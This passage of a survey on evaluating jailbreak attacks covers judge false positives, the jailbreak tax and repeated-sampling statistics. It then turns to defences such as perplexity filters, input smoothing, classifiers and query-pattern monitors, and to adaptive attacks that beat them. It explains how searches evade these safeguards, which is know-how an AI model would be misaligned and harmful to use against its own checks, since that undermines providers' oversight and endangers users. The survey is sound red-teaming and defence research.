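| Judge's false positive | What is 17 × 24? | "I can't multiply 17 by 24, but a calculator can." | The judge mistook a refusal for an answer |

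The judge also made an error in accepting "438" if its instructions were to check answers, but not if they were to detect refusals. The same judge can therefore have different false-positive rates in two audits.

### Why searches find a judge's errors

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* optimises a judge's rating and acknowledges that this rating equals the probability of harm only if the judge is well calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of replies rated 0.7 are harmful. A search selects for high ratings whether or not they are accurate.

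LLM judges can be easy to mislead. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted replies that were only punctuation, such as a colon, as correct answers up to 35% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser that raised its score by opening every explanation with technical terms that the judge rewarded but that added no meaning.

But a search can exploit a judge's error only if its proposer produces replies that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a maths judge rigged to accept any answer written outside the required box. In one experiment, the model being trained began exploiting this flaw by step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. A model that hadn't been primed to write such answers produced only five in 76,800 samples and never began exploiting the flaw.

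The share of flagged replies that are real successes, known as the judge's precision, also depends on how often the attack works:

```
precision = r·s / ( r·s + f·(1 − s) )

s = share of replies that are real successes
r = share of real successes that the judge flags
f = share of failures that the judge flags (false-positive rate)
```

Suppose a judge flags 90% of real successes (r = 90%) and 5% of failures (f = 5%). If half the replies are real successes, 95% of the flagged replies are real, but if only 1% are, that share falls to 15%. When an attack makes thousands of weak attempts, most of the flagged replies can therefore be false positives, even with a good judge.

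### StrongREJECT

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared judges with human raters. They used 17 attacks on four models, including one without safety training to ensure that some replies were harmful. Five people rated each of 1,361 replies, and the median rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, served as the correct score.

Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model that checks for a refusal and rates how specific and convincing the reply is:

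```
score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2
```

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. The last column below compares each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human ranking:

| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
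| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Checking for refusal phrases greatly overstated attack success and tended to rank the better attacks lower. This casts doubt on the results above that relied only on that check, including Lapid and colleagues' and LIAR's. The comparison is a little unfair to PAIR's judge, which rates whether a reply breaks rules rather than whether it is useful.

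Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, they applied 37 attacks to harmful requests and sent the modified requests to a model without safety training, which would have answered the originals anyway. They also applied the attacks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that best overcame refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

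### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without a judge. They made models refuse questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology, and then attacked them. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

```
tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before
```

"Accuracy after" covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

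Before the attacks, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of school word problems. PAIR's tax was 91%, which implies an accuracy of about 8%. Telling the model to answer despite the instruction to refuse had no tax, so that instruction hadn't damaged its ability to solve the problems. Across the eight attacks, the success rate had no clear relationship with the tax.

The tax also appeared when refusals came from a model's own safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded arithmetic problems to mention dangerous objects, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but attacks lowered accuracy by up to 26% compared with accuracy on similar problems about harmless things such as unicorns.

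A model may answer wrongly because the attack changed the question's meaning or because the model reasoned worse, and the tax doesn't distinguish between the two. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's proposer to keep the core of each question unchanged, but TAP still reduced the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%. The proposer may not have followed the instruction, or the added context may have distracted the model.

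These results conflict with StrongREJECT's, where PAIR was among the most effective attacks. A likely reason is that StrongREJECT rates how convincing a reply is, not whether it is correct, so a detailed, confident derivation of 438 could score highly.

The tax is smaller for some newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 attacks on five sets of biology questions. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such reduction between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

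The types of attack may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues inserted each question into a fixed template, and 19 of their templates also put it into a cipher. A stronger model can decode a cipher, but it can't recover a number that PAIR left out when rewriting a question. The results therefore don't show that PAIR's tax has fallen, though they do show that a search-based attack can have a low tax. One of the 28 attacks used gradient-free search to find a prefix and left the question unchanged, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under it.

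### How often judges are wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and checks the reply against each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

A judge can get the overall success rate nearly right while misclassifying many replies. In Mu's second set, people counted 73 of 330 replies as successes, or 22%. The published precision and recall imply that JailbreakBench's judge flagged about 85, or 26%. About 55 of those were real successes, and the 18 it missed partly offset the 30 false positives.

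*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance, with four judges right only slightly more than half the time on average. The study collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under five attacks, then tested the judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each model and attack.

For that result, people labelled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged. This removed the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so the figure describes accuracy on difficult cases and is compatible with Mu's results.

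That first judge's precision is harder to establish because the paper's counts and percentages conflict. The paper counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, which would make the precision 22%, but it prints the percentages the other way round. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the lowest harm rating was the most common. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), human raters confirmed 94.2% of the successes that a majority of three judges had flagged. Different judges and labelling rules may contribute to this gap, and different attacks could too, since precision rises with the share of replies that really succeed.

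Judge errors don't always raise the success rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates that its judge flags 12% of failures and misses 15% of successes, and puts the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. With those figures:

```
reported rate = 0.85·s + 0.12·(1 − s) = 0.12 + 0.73·s
```

The measured success rate is within 2.5 points of the true rate only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. An attack that never worked would appear to succeed 12% of the time, and one that worked 90% of the time would appear to succeed 78% of the time. These figures assume one reply is judged per request. False positives matter much more when an attack is tried repeatedly.

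### Keeping the best of twenty tries

Suppose an attack never works, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of failures. If the attacker tries 20 prompts per request and counts any flagged reply as a success, and if the errors are independent, the reported success rate is:

```
1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%
```

Suppose a search tries 20 prompts per request and counts the request as a success if the judge accepts any of the responses. If the judge's errors are independent, JADES's false-positive rates of 3.9% and 5.8% would give an attack that never works measured success rates of 55% and 70%. With a 5% false-positive rate, an attack that really worked on 30% of requests would have a measured success rate of about 75%.

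More attempts can't correct a faulty test of whether an attack succeeded. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about generating programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests miss some bugs, further attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

In practice, a judge's errors are not independent. Twenty tries at one request often produce similar replies, and a judge that misreads one is likely to misread the others. Some requests are also harder to judge. Suppose the false-positive rate is 10% for half the requests and zero for the rest. The average is still 5%, but 20 tries now give a false success rate of 44%. If the judge always misjudged the same 5% of requests and never the others, the false success rate would stay at 5% however many tries the attacker made.

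Judges make some of the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but only 17% to 30% on replies that all the other judges got wrong.

Feedback can push the false success rate above 64%. If the search shifts toward replies that the judge scores highly, later tries are more likely to exploit the judge's errors. For example, if the false-positive rate is 5% for the first ten tries and 15% for the next ten, the chance of at least one false success rises to 88%. The calculation that assumes independent tries therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit.

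*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for these errors by multiplying success rates by the judge's precision. In its main example, this moved Best-of-N Jailbreaking, which samples repeatedly without feedback, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses this formula for a request with K flagged replies:

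```
P(at least one real success) = 1 − (1 − precision)^K
```

At a precision of 22%, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being a real success, and ten have a 92% chance of including at least one, though the second figure again assumes independence. Ten near-copies of a misread refusal are hardly better evidence than one, so the correction can itself exaggerate success. After applying the correction, the researchers still found that their search clearly improved results, although the search had optimised an imperfect judge's score.

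### Keeping the meaning fixed

A simple defence against semantic drift is to reject any rewrite whose embedding is too far from the original's. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the rewrite "How many hours are there in 17 days?" has the same answer but looks quite different. A threshold loose enough to allow it would probably also allow "What is 17 × 42?", which looks very similar to the original but has a different answer.

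A language model can check more directly whether a rewritten prompt keeps the original meaning, as in *SECA*'s equivalence test and TAP's off-topic pruning. *DARWIN* (2026), which generates attacks to train a safety filter, discards rewrites that change the task, make it vague or add a new goal. Such checks need extra model calls and can be wrong. TAP's high jailbreak tax shows that pruning doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

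Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, try to prevent drift while the search writes the prompt. Their proposer is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The search, GCD, works like this:

1. Start with 80 blank tokens.
2. Pick a quarter of the positions at random and get 32 likely tokens for each from the diffusion model.
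3. Draw 64 of these 640 options and provisionally fill any remaining blanks.
4. Score each complete prompt by how likely it makes a chosen opening, with a penalty for unnatural text.
5. Keep the best token and repeat, for up to 800 steps or an hour.

After finding prompts that produce the opening, GCD uses two language models to choose the one with the most harmful full reply. Turbal and colleagues then scored the results with two other judges, using 48 requests:

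| Attack | Llama 3 8B: HarmBench | Llama 3 8B: StrongREJECT | Qwen 2.5 7B: HarmBench | Qwen 2.5 7B: StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | 85% | 0.72 | 98% | 0.78 |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0.16 | 92% | 0.81 |
| GCG | 0% | 0.01 | 69% | 0.49 |
| PAIR | 4% | 0.14 | 25% | 0.52 |

GCD's lead on Llama is larger than a typical false-positive rate could explain, and it appears under both judges. The choice of judge matters more on Qwen, where HarmBench's classifier puts GCG 44 points ahead of PAIR but StrongREJECT puts PAIR slightly ahead.

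The comparison is unfair to GCG because Turbal and colleagues compressed the target models to save memory. On the uncompressed Llama model, GCG's HarmBench score was 25% instead of zero.

GCD needs many more queries and greater access to produce fluent prompts. At 64 candidates per step, a full search scores 51,200 prompts per request, compared with at most 90 in PAIR's original tests, and it needs the target's output probabilities. A fluent prompt can still be unrelated to the original request, so GCD relies on its instructions to the diffusion model and on an opening that restates the request. Turbal and colleagues use the StrongREJECT score as a proxy for the jailbreak tax, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so questions with known answers would be a better test.

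### Which conclusions hold up

The audits do not overturn the basic finding that searches can get safety-trained models to give harmful replies. Human raters confirmed that many such replies were harmful, and Zhu and colleagues found that an attacked model can keep most of its ability.

Large differences between attacks' success rates are credible if the attacks had the same number of tries and a separate judge scored one final reply per request. Small differences aren't credible even under these conditions. Comparisons between a single try and the best of many aren't credible either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

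Judge errors make the steady rise in success with repeated sampling harder to interpret. If the judge's false-positive rate varies between requests, these errors alone can produce a similar curve, for the same reason that requests of unequal difficulty produce a power law.

Some of the earlier evidence barely depends on judges. TROPT and *Claudini* ranked token searches mainly by loss, so judge errors have little effect on those rankings. When an attack tries to make a model choose a wrong multiple-choice answer, researchers can compare the reply with a known answer, but they still need to check that the rewrite hasn't changed the question.

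## Trials against defences and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far attacked models that answered every query. A commercial chatbot has other safeguards around its model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers that screen conversations and offline detection of abuse, and it treats accounts that it considers higher-risk more cautiously. Each kind of defence interferes with a different part of the search:

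| Defence | What it disrupts | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Proposing: it rules out unreadable candidates | Refuses some unusual but harmless text |
| Random changes to the input | Scoring: the model never receives the exact prompt | Extra model runs and worse answers |
| Classifiers | Scoring: the attacker gets a block instead of a reply | Refuse some harmless requests on sensitive topics |
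| Hidden probabilities | Scoring: only the text remains | Developers lose a useful output |
| Prices, query limits and bans | The number of queries | Restrict some heavy users |
| Monitoring of query patterns | Repetition: it links similar queries | Refuses harmless requests that resemble an attack |

Per-query prices do little to deter short searches. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, a search as long as GCG's would cost $256, but PAIR's 90 queries would cost nine cents. Bans can stop even a short search, because the provider can count blocked requests as warning signs.

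### Perplexity filters

Token searches usually produce unreadable text, and a perplexity filter refuses prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defences, cites an earlier finding that nearly 90% of GCG's strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

A filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 20 suffix tokens with a perplexity of 5,000:

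```
whole prompt  =  exp( 0.8 × ln 20 + 0.2 × ln 5,000 )  ≈  60
suffix alone  =  5,000
```

*LatentBreak* (2025) instead measures perplexity in a short window that slides along the prompt. With the threshold set to refuse 0.5% of harmless prompts, this filter reduced the success rates of GCG, GBDA and the template-based random search almost to zero, but an attack that kept the prompt readable still often succeeded.

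The same filter also stopped AutoDAN, whose prompts are meant to be readable. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) instead pooled prompts from four attacks and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. The published counts imply that 827 of the 832 removed prompts came from GCG and only two from AutoDAN. Both results can be right, because AutoDAN's prompts can have lower perplexity than GCG's, and so escape the 20% cut, while still exceeding a threshold based on harmless prompts.

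Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, and it flagged none in 3,000 records. This was almost inevitable, because they had defined these prompts as having ordinary perplexity. The records also reuse 100 prompts, so there were far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Still, a perplexity filter probably does little against PAIR, TAP and other searches that produce ordinary sentences.

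The cost depends on the threshold. Refusing 0.5% of harmless prompts means 5,000 wrong refusals per million.

### Random changes to the input

A suffix from a token search often works only if nearly every character is right. SmoothLLM, one of the defences in Pratap and colleagues' audit, takes advantage of this:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change some characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
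4. Use a classifier to decide which replies are jailbroken, and go with the majority.

If α is the chance that the random changes break the attack in one copy, the defence works with probability:

```
P(defence works)  =  Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)      for t from N/2 to N
```

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives the defence a 99% chance of working, but an α of 0.2 gives it only a 3% chance. Voting therefore helps if the changes usually break the attack and hurts if they usually don't.

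In the original tests, changing 10% of the characters reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. Pratap and colleagues found that random changes could make attacks with fluent prompts more successful. One possible reason is the majority vote. If a model resists a prompt 20% of the time and the changes make no difference, the formula gives a resistance rate of 3% after the vote. Random changes can also turn a refused request into a successful one, which is how Best-of-N Jailbreaking works.

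Another defence, Erase-and-Check, deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each version. If the attack is a suffix of at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original harmful request. The defence therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter would catch that request alone. This guarantee does not cover attacks that rewrite the whole prompt, because they have no separate suffix to remove.

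SmoothLLM needs N model runs per request and makes ordinary answers measurably worse. Erase-and-Check gives its filter many chances to make a mistake, just as repeated attempts do for a judge. With d = 20 and a 1% error rate per version, it would refuse 19% of harmless prompts if the errors were independent, and fewer if they tended to fall on the same prompts.

Hong and colleagues tested nine defences on the same requests and models. Some defences reduced harmful replies but made models worse at harmless tasks, and a defence could turn a safe reply into a harmful one. The researchers also warn that a low attack success rate may mean only that the model couldn't carry out the altered request, which would make the model look safer than it is.

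### Classifiers trained on attacks

A classifier can learn to recognise harmful meaning, so it can catch attacks that read like ordinary text. It also deprives the search of information, because a blocked query returns no reply for the proposer to learn from and every blocked candidate gets the same score.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training examples are synthetic, generated from a written set of rules about what to allow. An earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. The new version has two stages:

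1. A very cheap classifier checks every conversation using the model's own internal activations.
2. A more accurate combination of classifiers examines only the suspicious conversations and decides whether to block them.

In a trial on real traffic, the new version flagged 500 requests per million (0.05%) instead of 3,800. The rate is low partly because the classifiers cover a narrow range of topics.

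The classifiers now judge each reply together with the prompt. To test this change, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to find attacks that got the model to answer most of eight forbidden questions in reasonable detail. They found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older classifiers and two in 226,000 against a version that included the change. The new rate is less than half the old one, but this is weak evidence of an improvement, because chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new system about a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally robust.

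Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that its classifiers block some harmless requests by design. They interfere with legitimate security work less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. On most interfaces, an older model answers the flagged requests, so a user whose harmless request is flagged usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

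### Monitoring for repeated queries

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports an automated attack that succeeded against deployed Anthropic and OpenAI safeguards with text-only access. The Institute used accounts exempt from bans and expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. The paper recommends layered defences and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries.

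A search has to send many similar queries, which a classifier can't notice if it judges each one separately. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor that looks for this repetition:

1. Convert each query to an embedding and group it with similar earlier queries, whichever account they came from.
2. Once a group is large enough, have a second language model read a sample of its queries together.
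3. If they look like an attack, block every later query that falls into the group.

From then on, the search receives only blocks from that group, so it can't tell which candidates are better. Sabolić and colleagues ran two existing attacks without adapting them to the monitor:

| | Each query judged alone | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Success rate of the Institute's attack | 77% | 0% |
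| Harmless prompts blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

PAIR got three of the 35 harmful requests past the monitor, or 9%. A prompt counted as a success if the defence let it through, and the experiment didn't test whether a model would then have answered it.

The monitor's main weakness is that it would wrongly block 35,000 harmless prompts per million, ten times as many as the classifier alone. Ordinary users also send similar requests, and once the monitor has blocked a group, it refuses every harmless query that falls into that group. The attack runs contained no ordinary traffic, so the experiment measured the monitor's benefit and its wrongful blocking under different conditions. Sabolić and colleagues also found that attackers who adapt to the monitor can still succeed.

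*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) uses similar monitoring to find cyberattacks spread across several accounts. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1.47% of harmless activity. The best conventional monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate.

As with judges, most flags are false when real attacks are rare. If one conversation in a thousand belonged to an attack, only about 4% of conversations flagged at these rates would. A provider that banned every flagged account would ban mostly innocent users, so these flags are better used to start a closer review.

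### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Many of the favourable results above come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, while others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page.

They used four kinds of attack. The first followed gradients, and the second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The third was a genetic search in which a language model suggested the mutations. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated attacks had these success rates:

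| Type of defence | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting | Search | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | Gradient | 96% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
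| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Search | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Secret check | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

On fixed lists of old attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, so judge errors don't explain the difference.

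Fixed lists of prompts are misleading partly because they are small and often resemble the examples that a defence's designers used. They also don't test a defence against repeated attempts. A defence that stops 99% of the prompts on a list could still fail against an attacker who tries the same request hundreds of times.

Nasr and colleagues usually chose the kind of attack they expected to work against each defence, so the table doesn't show which kind is best. They attacked RPO with both reinforcement learning and gradients, and the results were nearly equal. Even so, they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

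The trials also provide little evidence about the resources needed to defeat these defences. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had ample computing power, and they gave their search access to the filters' confidence scores, which a company can hide. They still think filters are worth using against less determined attackers.

### Human and automated attackers

People did better than the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' trials. On a selected set of tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on every task. This comparison favours people because it compares the best result from a large group with the result of one program.

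OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. On a copy of an earlier prompt-injection competition, the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, none of which it had seen in training, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, but automated attackers have clearly become much stronger.

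OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI also reports that the model lost no ordinary abilities and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. The 0.05% figure is weaker evidence of how well the model resists other attackers, because it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

The same caution applies to tests built from known attacks. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, and it ran new automated attacks on Astra to look for other weaknesses.

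Anthropic's system card describes four tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards:

| Tester | Attackers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated | Up to 400 calls per attempt | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | People | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | People and automated | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable in an attack |
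| Gray Swan | Automated | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two |

Four of Trajectory Labs' sessions ended with a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. Both of Gray Swan's successes were on dual-use questions, whose answers have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. The tests had different tasks and budgets, so they don't show whether people or programs were the better attackers.

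An outside study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), supports the idea that search is now a more serious threat than fixed tricks. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1 and requires four of five judge models to agree on each success.

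In Gray Swan's first red teaming contest, in 2024, people could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The company's chief executive says that models have since become substantially more robust. The latest contest offered $300,000 for prompt injections against AI agents. These attacks take more technical skill to set up than chatbot jailbreaks, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. A fall in successful attacks could therefore partly reflect a smaller pool of skilled attackers.

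### What successes and failures can show

One confirmed success proves that a weakness exists under the test conditions, but an ordinary user may not be able to exploit it, especially if the testers were exempt from bans or could see information that the product normally hides.

Failed attacks can't prove that a weakness is absent. Suppose each independent try succeeds with probability p, and n tries all fail. The usual 95% upper limit on p comes from:

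```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,     so     p ≈ 3/n
```

Gray Swan's attacker failed on all 100 clearly harmful questions, but its true success rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3%. A better attacker might succeed much more often.

Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier two-stage version of their classifiers in a programme that paid people to break it. Participants sent 569,000 queries, but none found one jailbreak that got the model to answer all the target questions in nearly full detail. Expert testers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The final version withstood more than 1,700 hours of human testing, but Anthropic says in a later system card that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

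The effort an attack takes is often more informative than whether it succeeds. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it tested, but that the time required for some rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Bypassing safeguards took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were barely more resistant than less capable ones, and Davies attributes the improvements to developers' work on safeguards.
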